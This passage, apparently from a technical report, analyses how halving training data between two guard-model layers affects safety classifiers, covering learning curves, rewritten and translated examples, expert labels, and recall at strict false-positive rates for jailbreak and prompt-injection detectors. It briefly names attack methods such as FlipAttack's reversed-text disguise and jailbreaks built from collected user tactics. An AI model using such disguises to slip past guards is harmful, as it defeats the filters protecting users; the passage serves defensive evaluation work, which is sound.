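The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the test set had only about 260 or 300 replies and the paper gives one result per training-set size. A difference of 3.5 points is roughly ten replies. But ForeSight and Latent Guard both improved each time the training set grew, so the upward trend is unlikely to be due to chance. With around 2,000 examples and a hard task, splitting the data will probably lower each layer's score by several points.

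### Flat curves that do not show saturation

The RoBERTa classifier hardly learned anything. It scored exactly 49.84 at all four data sizes, which is very unlikely if its predictions were changing as the data grew. Its row in the table therefore doesn't support using a disjoint split, even though removing three-quarters of the data didn't lower the score.

The paper's main results, in which each method trains on one benchmark at a time, support this reading. If F1 is averaged over the two classes, RoBERTa's score in six of the ten settings equals that of a classifier that calls every reply harmless. On one benchmark, such a classifier would be 98.9% accurate because almost none of the replies are harmful. The first ten tokens of a reply often contain little evidence of whether it is harmful, so RoBERTa may have had too little information at any of these sizes.

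TPC shows how such a curve can mislead. Its score was identical at 25% and 50% of the pool, rose by almost 13 points at 75%, and was 14.8 points higher with the full pool than with half. A team that had tested only the two smaller sizes would have wrongly concluded that more data was useless. Before a team reads a flat curve as saturation, it should check that the classifier clearly beats one that gives every item the same label. For a guard built on a language model, it should also compare the result with the untuned model's score.

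A flat curve can also mean that the model learned the task earlier, from other data. *PSRT* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method for speeding up reasoning guards worked about as well with 2,500 or 5,000 training examples as with 40,000. If read as a learning curve for guards, this result would be the strongest evidence so far that splitting the data in half barely reduces performance, since it covers four halvings.

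However, the experiment started from finished guards, not a general-purpose model. Zhao and colleagues applied PSRT to three guards from *GuardReasoner* (2025) and drew their 2,500 to 40,000 examples from GuardReasonerTrain, the training set built for those guards. Writing an explanation for every prompt is slow, so PSRT replaces the explanation with a fixed block of 250 vectors, inserted after the prompt. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the guard's own parameters.

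If the guards had already been trained on all of GuardReasonerTrain, even the smallest run made use of the full set, and its 2,500 examples were needed only to train the guard to give its verdict without the explanation. The vectors also started from good values, because the method initializes them to the average of the explanations in the training data, and an average over 2,500 texts is close to the average over 40,000. The experiment did not test what happens when the guard itself is trained on only half the examples, which is what a team planning a split wants to know.

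The size test also covered only four ordinary benchmarks, with results shown as a graph. Elsewhere in the paper, the same training had very uneven effects on jailbreak detection. On FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its text, recall rose from 1% to 96% for the largest guard and fell from 30% to under 1% for the middle one. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely reflected these changes, so a flat curve on them would be little evidence of how well the guards detect attacks, even if the guards had started from scratch.

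### Starting from an existing guard

Fine-tuning an existing guard model is a reasonable strategy, and one of the first papers on guard models, *Llama Guard* (2023), tried it. Inan, Upasani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Meta's own labeled prompts and replies, then fine-tuned the resulting guard on growing fractions of ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 real exchanges between users and a chatbot, labeled under a different definition of harm. The guard needed less ToxicChat data to adapt than the plain Llama 2 model did.

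The earlier training serves the same purpose as the 20,000 English posts in Röttger and colleagues' experiments. Today's base models are much better, so the size of the 2023 advantage is mainly of historical interest. But a team with few examples of its own could still start both layers from a public guard and lose less accuracy when it halves its data. Both layers would then inherit that guard's mistakes, so the team would gain accuracy but lose some of the independence it wanted.

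### Comparing guards with different amounts of data

Nobody has published a learning curve for guards trained on millions of examples. One alternative is to compare finished guards, as *TRACE* does with two that Alibaba built on the same base model, Qwen3-8B. Qwen3Guard-8B was trained on 1.19 million examples and YuFeng-XGuard-8B on 2.80 million. The benchmark tests guards on prompts, final replies, and reasoning traces, which are the intermediate text a reasoning model produces before its reply.

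The guard with more data scored 8.5 points higher on reasoning traces and 2.5 points higher on replies, but 0.2 points lower on prompts. The paper suggests that more training data may improve a guard, but calls the comparison "suggestive rather than causal" because data quality, labeling and fine-tuning could also explain the gap.

The comparison is at best weak evidence for the effect of more data. YuFeng-XGuard had 2.35 times as much data, or 1.2 doublings. If data explained the whole difference, each doubling would have added about 7 points on reasoning traces and nothing on prompts, with training sets more than 200 times larger than the size at which NVIDIA's average levelled off. Each family also has a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on the same set as its larger one. The pattern is quite different between these smaller models, where YuFeng-XGuard leads by 2.8 points on prompts,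 4.8 on traces and 0.1 on replies.

The results for the other guards in the benchmark don't fit a simple effect of size any better. The table lists the guards with published training-set sizes, using the largest version of each.

| Guard | Training examples | F1 on prompts | F1 on reasoning traces | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 10,500 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 13,997 | 39.9 | 24.3 | 34.7 |
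| WildGuard | 86,759 | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Octopus | 200,000 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| NemotronGuard | 514,617 | 86.0 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1.19 million | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard-8B | 1.91 million | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 2.80 million | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

Safety classifiers trained on more data tend to score higher, but they are also newer and mostly start from better base models. Octopus and NemotronGuard beat Qwen3Guard on reasoning traces despite training on less than half as many examples. WildGuard, trained on a fourteenth as much data as Qwen3Guard, comes within about 2 points of it on prompts but trails it by 16 points on reasoning traces. The coverage of the training examples seems to matter at least as much as their number.

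Even guards from one developer can differ for reasons unrelated to the amount of data. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark separate from the PolyGuard model in the table, tested 19 guards against rules taken from more than 150 published safety policies. Newer guards in a series covered more kinds of risk but could do worse on common ones. On the part of the benchmark based on the EU's AI Act, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 47.8 and Llama Guard 4 only 5.3, while on social media messages the newer guard was ahead by 12 points. Since two versions of one product can differ this much, an 8.5-point gap between two different products is weak evidence about the value of another million examples.

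## How many useful examples a training set contains

In the power law, n is the number of examples drawn independently from the same traffic, each with the label the classifier needs. Rows in real training sets seldom meet these conditions. Some reword or translate other rows, some belong to categories that reveal little about the one in question, and some have no label for the task. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a family of small encoders to detect both harmful text and personal data such as names and card numbers. Only 108,702 of their 467,273 training examples mark personal data, so n for that task is less than a quarter of the total.

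The next table compares five training sets in current use. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) counts the rows of WildGuardMix by category. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes Aegis 2.0, and *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CHILLGuardTrain, a Chinese training set with 31 categories of harm. The size of Qwen3Guard's training set comes from the *TRACE* benchmark.

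| Training set | Examples | Share harmful | Smallest labeled category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | about 32,300 | – | – |
| WildGuardMix | 86,759 | 53% of prompts | 1,482 (misinformation that causes material harm) |
| CHILLGuardTrain | 405,007 | 33% | about 4,250, if the categories are equal |
| GLiNER Guard | 467,273 | – | 91 (accounts on messaging apps) |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million | – | – |

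The 53% comes from adding published counts. Yu and colleagues aimed for categories of roughly equal size, so the 4,250 is the number of harmful examples divided by the 31 categories.

### Small categories

GLiNER Guard's rarest label appears 91 times, while its most common one, for a person's name, appears 52,754 times. A random split would put about 45 of the 91 in each half, but by chance one half could get 36 and the other 55.

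Even a carefully balanced dataset has few examples of some categories. Only 264 rows of WildGuardMix are jailbreaks that ask for help with copyright violations. A 50,000-row set with the same proportions would have about 152, and halving it would leave about 76.

Data that resembles ordinary traffic is much less balanced. Suppose 5% of 50,000 rows are harmful and these fall into 20 categories, with the second category half as common as the first, the third a third as common as the first, and so on.

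| | Full set | Half |
|---|---|---|
| All rows | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Harmful rows | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Most common category | 695 | 347 |
| 10th category | 69 | 35 |
| 20th category | 35 | 17 |

The hate-speech curves suggest that halving a training set of 50,000 posts lowers F1 by less than a point, but Röttger and colleagues' models lost 2.5 to 8.9 points when trained on 100 posts instead of 200. Most of the categories in this example have fewer than 200 rows even before the split. A team can at least avoid a lopsided split by dividing each category separately (a stratified split).

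These small counts are somewhat less of a problem than they appear, because a classifier can also learn about a category from other categories and from pretraining. A random 5,000 rows of WildGuardMix contain only about 85 from its smallest category and 15 copyright jailbreaks. Yet the guards that Sreedhar and colleagues trained on such subsets scored about as well on average as the guard trained on the full dataset. They did not report F1 by category, so lower scores on the rare categories could have gone unnoticed.

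A rare category is also missing from the counts if the dataset has no label for it. Ghosh and colleagues sorted WildGuardMix by topic and found little about the sexual abuse of children or about suicide and self-harm, neither of which has its own category there. In their own project, annotators could describe a harm in free text when no category fitted. Those descriptions produced nine more categories, all sparse.

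Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj (2024), in *How much data do you need?*, offer a way to put class counts into the learning curve. They replace n with a weighted sum, where n₁ is the number of examples of class 1 and β₁ is the value of one such example:

n → β₁n₁ + β₂n₂ + … + β_k·n_k

Estimating the weights takes many training runs on subsets with different class proportions. A large random sample has nearly the same proportions as the full set, so training on it can't show which class matters. Mühlenstädt and Frtunikj used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. They chose subsets whose class proportions differed as much as possible, with 45 mixtures at each of nine sizes.

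Suppose a harmful example is worth ten harmless ones. A set with 1,000 harmful and 19,000 harmless examples then counts as 29,000 harmless ones. Halving every class also halves this weighted total, so the halving factor is still 2^b. The weights matter when the team replaces the lost data. The halved set is missing 10,000 rows, but 1,450 new harmful examples would restore its weighted total to 29,000. These weights are invented, and a real harmful example is worth less once the classifier has been trained on many like it.

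### Rewrites of the same example

Developers often enlarge a dataset by having a language model rewrite existing examples. In WildGuardMix, 35,642 rows contain only 17,821 different prompts, because each prompt appears once with a reply that refuses and once with a reply that complies. Rao and colleagues created the jailbreaks by having a program rewrite plainly worded requests, disguising each one with two to seven tactics that it had collected from real users. They removed generated prompts that shared too many short word sequences, which catches near copies but not the same request in different words. Only about 13% of the rows come from real conversations with chatbots or from prompts that people wrote for earlier safety datasets.

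Translation has a similar effect. GLiNER Guard's training data includes WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0 and Russian versions of both.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they use a simple correction. If each original example, or seed, has r versions whose information overlaps by a correlation ρ, then n rows are worth about

n / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

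With five versions of each seed and a correlation of 0.8, 10,000 rows are equivalent to about 2,400 unrelated ones. The formula describes the accuracy of an average, so it is only a rough guide for a classifier.

Rewriting existing prompts can still add useful examples. Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter guard on CHILLGuardTrain alone, and it scored an F1 of 78.9 on their test set. They then had a language model write four new versions of every training prompt, which would bring the total to about 2 million rows, and a guard trained on the enlarged set scored 84.4. Next, they trained the rewriting model to produce versions that the guard misclassified. A new guard trained with these rewrites scored 89.8 on about the same number of rows, so the last 5 points came from better rewrites rather than from additional data.

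Some of that gain may come from test prompts that closely resemble training prompts. Yu and colleagues collected 46,742 real prompts from working chatbot services and rewrote them into 109,312 new ones, using disguises such as words that sound alike, historical allusions and irony. They put 77,351 of the rewrites in the training set and 31,961 in the test set, where they make up 62% of the rows. They guarantee that no sample appears in both sets, but two rewrites of the same prompt could still be split between them. If a prompt had two rewrites, assigned at random, and one was in the test set, the other would have a 71% chance of being in the training set.

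Leakage probably doesn't explain most of the guard's success. It beat the strict version of Qwen3Guard-8B by 12 points on this test and by 5 to 18 points on four public benchmarks. But a team that measures its own learning curve on a leaky test set will learn little about how much halving the training data hurts detection of new attacks.

Rewrites also undermine the split itself. If the team shuffles rows and sends each one to either layer at random, versions of the same seed end up on both sides:

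| Versions of each seed | Seeds that a layer sees at least once | Seeds that both layers see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 75% |
| 5 | 97% | 94% |

With five versions per seed, each layer loses half its rows but only 3% of its seeds. The split therefore seems to barely reduce performance, but it provides almost none of the protection the team wanted, because a mislabeled seed will usually cause errors in both layers. The remedy is to assign all versions of a seed to the same layer, and to keep the test set's seeds and their versions out of both. Halving then reduces performance more, because each layer loses half of the seeds.

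### Google's 250 to 450 expert labels

A Google experiment on unsafe advertisements shows how little the number of training examples can matter. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) fine-tuned two small Gemini models, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, on two classification tasks of different difficulty. For each task, they compared training on about 100,000 crowdworker labels with training on 250 to 450 expert labels.

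To choose examples for experts to label, a language model first labeled a large pool of ads from a short description of the policy. A program then grouped the ads with each label into clusters of similar items and looked for overlaps between clusters of violations and clusters of harmless ads. From these overlaps, it picked pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels. Experts labeled the pairs, and the team fine-tuned the model on some of their labels and tested it on the rest. The team repeated the process with the improved model until the scores stopped rising, which took six rounds on the easier task and five on the harder one.

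Krause and Chang did not use precision and recall, because even policy experts disagree about many ads. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two labelers agree beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance.

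| Agreement with experts (κ) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Smaller model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |

With the expert labels, the larger model's agreement rose by 55% to 65% but remained slightly below the crowdworkers'. The smaller model's agreement was essentially unchanged, even with several hundred times fewer labels. However, its kappas were only 0.13 to 0.25, so it had learned too little for this result to be more than very weak evidence of how much data the task needs.

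The experiment is not a learning curve, because much more than the size changed:

- Experts replaced crowdworkers, and their labels were far more consistent.
- The examples came from the border between harmful and harmless ads.
- About 40% of the expert-labeled examples were violations, compared with about 5% of the crowd-labeled ones.
- The model learned over several rounds, and each round's examples depended on its earlier mistakes.

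The total number of labels fell by a factor of 250 to 400, but the number of harmful examples fell by a factor of only 30 to 50, because violations made up a larger share of the experts' labels. The crowd's 100,000 labels included about 5,000 violations, and the experts' included roughly 100 to 160.

The test may also have favored the expert-trained models. The program picked pairs of near-identical ads, and the team then randomly split the labels between training and testing, so one ad in a pair could be in the test set and the other in the training set.

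Random mistakes in the crowd's labels can't account for the result. If crowdworkers also called 40% of the selected ads violations, a kappa of 0.41 means they disagreed with the experts on about 28% of those ads. Under a common rule from learning theory, when a share η of labels is wrong at random, each label is about (1 − 2η)² as useful as a correct one. The 100,000 crowd labels would then be as useful as about 19,000 correct ones, still far more than 250. A consistent misreading of the policy would do more damage, because more labels of the same kind only teach the model the misreading, and the error floor stays high however many the team buys.

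This suggests that halving the crowd's labels would have had little effect, but Krause and Chang did not test halving either the crowd's or the experts' labels. They report that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa with one another is above about 0.8.

### Meta's few hundred examples

Meta reached a similar result by changing the training method. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the right answer, with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to the same example, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better-rated answers more likely.

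One study tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads text and images, on three kinds of policy violation from Meta's own products. The training sets for reinforcement learning contained 661, 836 and 200 examples. The model trained on these often matched or beat the same model after supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Adding reinforcement learning to a model already fine-tuned on thousands of examples raised recall at 90% precision, the study's main measure, by 5 to 15 points. The gain was smaller when the earlier fine-tuning had used tens of thousands.

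Here too, the comparison changes more than the number of examples. The few hundred examples had high-quality labels, and the team had sampled them in the same way as its reference standard. The scoring rule could also use another language model's judgment of whether the reasoning followed the policy, so the classifier learned from more than the labels. Reinforcement learning also takes far more computation per example. On one task, recall at 90% precision rose from 0.18 to 0.85 when the team increased only the number of samples per training update, from 128 to 2,048. Changing a setting like that can easily have a larger effect than halving the data.

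Liu and colleagues then asked which of their examples were doing the work. They had Qwen3-8B judge each of 677 training examples six times and sorted them by the result. The model was right every time on the easy examples and wrong every time on the hard ones, and on the contested ones its answers varied. They trained on different subsets:

| Training examples | Number | F1 | 95% interval or similar range |
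|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Easy and contested | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Contested only | 61 | 0.88 | 0.86–0.89 |

Training on the 61 contested examples worked as well as training on all 677, and much better than training on 566 easy ones. (The published group sizes, including 76 hard examples, add up to 703. An easy group of 540 would fit both the total of 677 and the figure of 601 for the easy and contested examples combined.) According to the paper, removing the hard examples consistently helped, but F1 was slightly lower with only those removed. The results come from one task and one model.

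If the 61 contested examples contain most of the useful information, the dataset's effective sample size is closer to 61 than to 677. A random half would have about 30 of them, and by chance one layer might get 23 and the other 38. Nobody has reported how well the method works with 30.

### How long it takes to replace expert labels

Expert labels accumulate slowly. At Meta, policy makers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Training expert reviewers to apply it then takes about two months, after which they produce a few hundred labels per week. Many labels need several rounds of correction, and each round adds several weeks. According to Liu and colleagues, going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost of labeling at least tenfold. Hakimi and colleagues found that labels from a language model are far cheaper.

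A disjoint split therefore affects the two kinds of data very differently. Half of WildGuardMix is still more than 43,000 rows, over eight times the size at which Sreedhar and colleagues' average score levelled off. Halving a bulk dataset like this will probably do little damage if a team keeps related rows together and checks its rare categories.

Splitting a 400-example expert set in half leaves each layer with 200 examples, about 80 of them harmful. In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, cutting 400 random posts to 200 lowered F1 by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The loss could well be larger for a set from which experts and software have already removed redundant examples. A careless split of a set like Google's would also separate its matched pairs, which are similar ads with opposite labels, so neither layer could learn from the contrast between them.

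A team that has both kinds of data could split the bulk set between the two layers and train both on all the expert labels. A mistake in the bulk labels would then affect only one layer, though both would still learn from any mistakes the experts made.

A team could also give each layer its own expert set by using the model's repeated answers to find contested examples before anyone labels them. About 9% of Meta's examples were contested, so the team would need to screen roughly 680 similar items to find another 61. Reviewers who already know the policy could give those 61 a first label in less than a week.

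## From a small rise in error to lost precision and recall

Most of the measured curves plot F1 or accuracy, and halving a training set of several thousand examples usually lowers these scores by a point or two. But filter operators need to know how many harmful items get through and how many of the blocked items are harmless. When harmful items are rare, a small rise in error can change both numbers a lot.

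### Precision when harm is rare

Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate (not F1). Among N items, the filter correctly flags πRN harmful ones and wrongly flags (1 − π)FN harmless ones, so

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful and a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. With an exponent b of 0.3 and a floor of zero, halving the training data multiplies each error rate by 2^0.3, or 1.23. The miss rate rises from 10% to 12.3%, which lowers recall to 87.7%, and the false-positive rate rises to 1.23%.

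Many kinds of harm appear in far fewer than 1% of items. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that self-harm appeared in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI, and hateful threats in 0.017%. The table gives the results per million items at base rates of 1% and 0.04%.

| | 1% harmful, full data | 1% harmful, half the data | 0.04% harmful, full data | 0.04% harmful, half the data |
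|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught | 9,000 | 8,769 | 360 | 351 |
| Harmful items missed | 1,000 | 1,231 | 40 | 49 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 12,188 | 9,996 | 12,307 |
| Precision | 47.6% | 41.8% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

At the lower base rate, precision falls by less than a percentage point, but only because it was already so low. The number of false alarms per harmful item caught rises from 1.1 to 1.4 at a base rate of 1%, and from 28 to 35 at 0.04%, an increase of 26% in both cases. The base rate cancels out when the two ratios are compared, so reviewers' extra work from false alarms grows by the same proportion per catch however rare the harm is.

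This example is rather pessimistic for a team with plenty of data. Local exponents measured on hate-speech encoders, also calculated without a floor, were often near 0.05. If that exponent applied to both error rates, precision at a 1% base rate would fall only from 47.6% to 46.7%.

Uncertainty about the base rate can easily outweigh the effect of the split. In a separate random sample of OpenAI's traffic, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.09% of items instead of 0.04%. At that rate, the full-data classifier's precision would be 7.5%, more than twice the figure in the table. A team that wants to forecast precision should measure its own base rate before trying to estimate b to two decimal places.

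Rearranging the formula gives the false-positive rate a team can afford for a target precision P:

F = πR(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of predictive monitoring for language models, calls a monitor informative if it catches at least 75% of bad cases and has at least 70% precision at a base rate of 8%. A monitor with 75% recall meets this standard if its false-positive rate is at most about 2.8%. To keep 70% precision at a base rate of 1%, it would need a false-positive rate of at most 0.32%. At a base rate of 0.04%, the limit would be 0.013%, or about one false alarm in 7,800 harmless items.

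### Holding the false-positive rate fixed

In the example, halving the data increased both false positives and false negatives. Operators often don't let the false-positive rate rise, however. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) choose a false-positive rate and then find the threshold that produces it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measure recall at very low false-positive rates, because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks and even a small reduction in false alarms saves a lot of labor. When the false-positive rate is fixed, the whole loss from halving the data appears as lower recall.

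A simple model shows how large that loss can be. Suppose that the scores of harmless items follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of harmful items follow the same curve shifted up by a distance d. If the threshold is at z, then

F = 1 − Φ(z) and R = Φ(d − z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. A 1% false-positive rate puts z at 2.33, and a 0.1% rate puts it at 3.09. A better classifier has a larger d.

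With d = 3.6, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 89.9%. If halving the data lowers d to 3.48, the miss rate at that threshold rises by the same factor of 1.23 as before.

| False-positive rate | Recall, full data (d = 3.6) | Recall, half the data (d = 3.48) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 89.9% | 87.6% | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 69.5% | 65.2% | 4.3 |
| 0.01% | 45.3% | 40.6% | 4.7 |

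The loss in recall grows because a stricter threshold is closer to the peak of the harmful curve. When that curve shifts down by 0.12, the classifier misses the harmful items that had scored just above the threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is 1.27 standard deviations below the harmful mean. At 0.1% it is only 0.51 below, where harmful items are about twice as dense. The loss in percentage points is greatest where recall is about 50%. At even stricter thresholds it shrinks, but it keeps growing as a share of what the classifier still catches.

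In the first example, where the false-positive rate rose to 1.23%, a team could raise the threshold to bring the rate back to 1%. Under the two-curve model, recall would then fall from 90% to about 86%.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, apply the same kind of formula to harmful text. They fit normal curves to a guard's internal representations of toxic text and calculate how much of each curve lies above the threshold. For a guard built on BERT, they estimated coverage of 55% at a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error and 100% at a much more lenient one. Such a guard has many harmful items close to its threshold, so a small loss of quality could lower its recall sharply.

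Real scores can be far from normally distributed. Liu and colleagues found that when classifiers reason before answering, their scores tend to be near 0 or 1, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model produces its label. This leaves few useful thresholds in between. They smooth the scores by averaging over several samples of the model's reasoning.

### Why a balanced benchmark hides the loss

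Many benchmarks have roughly as many harmful items as harmless ones, and their users often leave the threshold somewhere in the middle. In the two-curve model, a threshold halfway between the means gives an F1 of 96.4% with the full data and 95.9% with half. Halving the data therefore lowers F1 by only 0.5 points, while it lowers recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate by 4.3 points. F1 changes little because the middle threshold lies in the gap between the two curves, where there are few items of either kind.

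The equal mix also hides how much false alarms lower precision when harmful items are rare. In the first worked example, precision falls from 47.6% to 41.8%. If half the items were harmful, it would fall only from 98.9% to 98.6%.

In a study commissioned by an IT company, Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) evaluated a commercial text-safety service. Its precision was 96% to 100% on balanced English test sets for six kinds of harm. Tuzhykov then assumed a base rate of 1%, took the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals for recall and false positives, and calculated lower bounds on precision of 8% to 20%.

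AUC, another common summary, is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. It averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Jacob and colleagues tested two detectors, PromptGuard and InjecGuard, with AUCs of 0.874 and 0.765. At a 1% false-positive rate, PromptGuard caught 12.8% of attacks and InjecGuard caught 20.4%, so the detector with the lower AUC was the better one to deploy. Even a perfect AUC doesn't guarantee good recall. The service that Tuzhykov tested had an AUC of 1.000 on gambling harm but still missed 14.4% of harmful cases because its decision rule put the cutoff in the wrong place, which more training data would not have fixed.

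A more useful summary is recall at 90% precision, which Meta's moderation team also uses. To calculate it, a team finds the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of flagged items are harmful, then measures the share of all harmful items that the classifier flags at that threshold. Precision depends on how common harmful items are in the test set, so the test set must have a realistic share of them or the team must reweight it.

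When a classifier weakens, its recall drops more at a fixed precision than at a fixed false-positive rate. Lower recall means fewer correct flags, so the team has to raise the threshold further to keep precision at 90%. With a base rate of 1%, lowering d from 3.6 to 3.48 reduces recall at 90% precision from 66.4% to 61.0%. With a base rate of 0.04%, recall falls from 26.5% to 21.3%, so the classifier catches about a fifth less harmful content.

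Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, show how far F1 and this kind of measure can diverge. They trained two classifiers to find risky accounts on the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. They used the same 8-billion-parameter base model and the same 40,989 labeled examples for both, but first trained one on text about the platform's policies.

| | Without policy text | With policy text |
|---|---|---|
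| Macro F1 | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| Recall at 90% precision | 83.4% | 84.7% |
| Recall at 95% precision | 56.2% | 71.3% |
| Recall at 95% precision, balanced test set | 78.1% | 79.5% |

The classifier with the slightly lower F1 had 15.1 points higher recall on risky accounts at 95% precision. The gap almost disappeared on the balanced set, which has about 200 accounts of each type. Nearly all the types are risky, so the 95% precision requirement is easy to meet and has no effect. In another test, Wu and colleagues shortened the policy text in the classifier's instructions, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points while recall at 95% precision fell by 4.4 points.

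These differences show that a flat F1 curve is weak evidence that splitting the data would be harmless at a strict threshold, although none of them came from the amount of labeled data.

### Recall at a strict threshold against training size

Few researchers have plotted the learning curve that a team would most want. The closest is from Jacob and colleagues, who trained detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an application passes to a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on up to 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks, and tested it on roughly 24,000 items from other datasets.

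| Training examples | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.981 | 62.0% | 50.4% | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.991 | 89.6% | 82.4% | 60.1% | 50.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.992 | 88.8% | 85.0% | 61.9% | 48.8% |
| 20,000 | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

Halving the full set lowers AUC by only 0.006. Recall falls by 6.0 points at a 1% false-positive rate, 2.8 at 0.5% and 3.4 at 0.1%, but rises by 1.3 at 0.05%. Cutting the data from 5,000 examples to 1,000 lowers recall by about 30 points at each of these false-positive rates, while AUC falls by 0.01.

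The results support the claim that summary scores hide the loss in recall, but not the claim that the loss grows steadily as the threshold gets stricter. Averaged over the two halvings from 20,000 examples to 5,000, recall fell by 2.6 or 2.7 points per halving at each of the three looser thresholds. The two-curve model also overestimates recall at strict thresholds. If d is set to match the full-data detector's 94.8% recall at 1%, the model predicts 80.6% at 0.1%, but the detector's actual recall was 65.3%. Some harmless texts apparently get much higher scores than a normal curve predicts.

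Noise probably accounts for much of the irregular pattern. A false-positive rate of 0.05% on this test set means at most a dozen false alarms, so a few unusual items determine the threshold. Jacob and colleagues also accepted any threshold within 25% of the target rate and chose thresholds on the test data, though they say they should have used separate data. They report one result per size. They also used the same training settings throughout, so the detectors trained on fewer examples probably received fewer updates, as NVIDIA's guards did.

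The choice of base model mattered more than halving the training data twice. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the 8-billion-parameter model caught 60.1% of attacks after training on 5,000 examples, while a 1-billion-parameter model caught 30.8% after training on all 20,000.

Piet and colleagues varied the training period instead of the number of examples. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on either one week or one month of labeled prompts and tested each resulting detector on later prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, both detectors caught 98.0% of jailbreaks. At 0.3%, the one-week detector caught 95.5% and the one-month detector 96.9%. The gap appears only at the stricter threshold, as the two-curve model predicts, but at 1.4 points it is smaller than the variation in the one-month detector's recall across repeated runs, which was about 2 points either way.

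The shorter period hurt performance more when the detectors then retrained every week on their own predictions. At a 0.3% false-positive rate, the detector that began with a month of human labels reached 99.8% recall, while the one that began with a week reached 97.3%. A team that plans to let its classifiers label new data should therefore be more cautious about splitting the first set of human labels.

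In *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance*, a study of Windows malware, Illes (2022) found that each doubling of the training set raised recall at a fixed false-positive rate by about 2 points for decision trees and 5 for random forests. Some detectors with more than 85% accuracy caught less than half of the malware at a 1% false-positive rate. These simple models learn from features of program files, so the gains may not be the same size for text.

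In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, extra training data raised recall most at the stricter threshold. Together, these results suggest that a team with 10,000 to 20,000 examples should allow for losing several points of recall at its working threshold, even if F1 drops by less than one point. There seems to be no comparable learning curve for a guard model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples.

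### How many test items it takes to see the loss

A two-point loss in recall is hard to detect on a small test set. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88%, with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If it tests the two classifiers on separate items, it needs about 3,800 harmful items for each. If it tests both on the same items and the classifiers disagree on 6%, it needs about 1,200 in total.

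Those figures are for known thresholds. In practice the team has to estimate the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, which takes many harmless items. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many false alarms the team observes. With 100 false alarms, the standard error of the false-positive rate is 10% of its value, and with 400 it is 5%. In the two-curve model, a 10% error in the false-positive rate shifts recall by 0.7 points at a 1% rate and by 1.0 point at 0.1%.

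The team needs 40,000 harmless items to observe 400 false alarms at a 1% false-positive rate, and 400,000 at 0.1%. With 40,000 harmless items and a 1% rate, it needs about 2,100 harmful items to detect the two-point loss, again assuming 6% disagreement.

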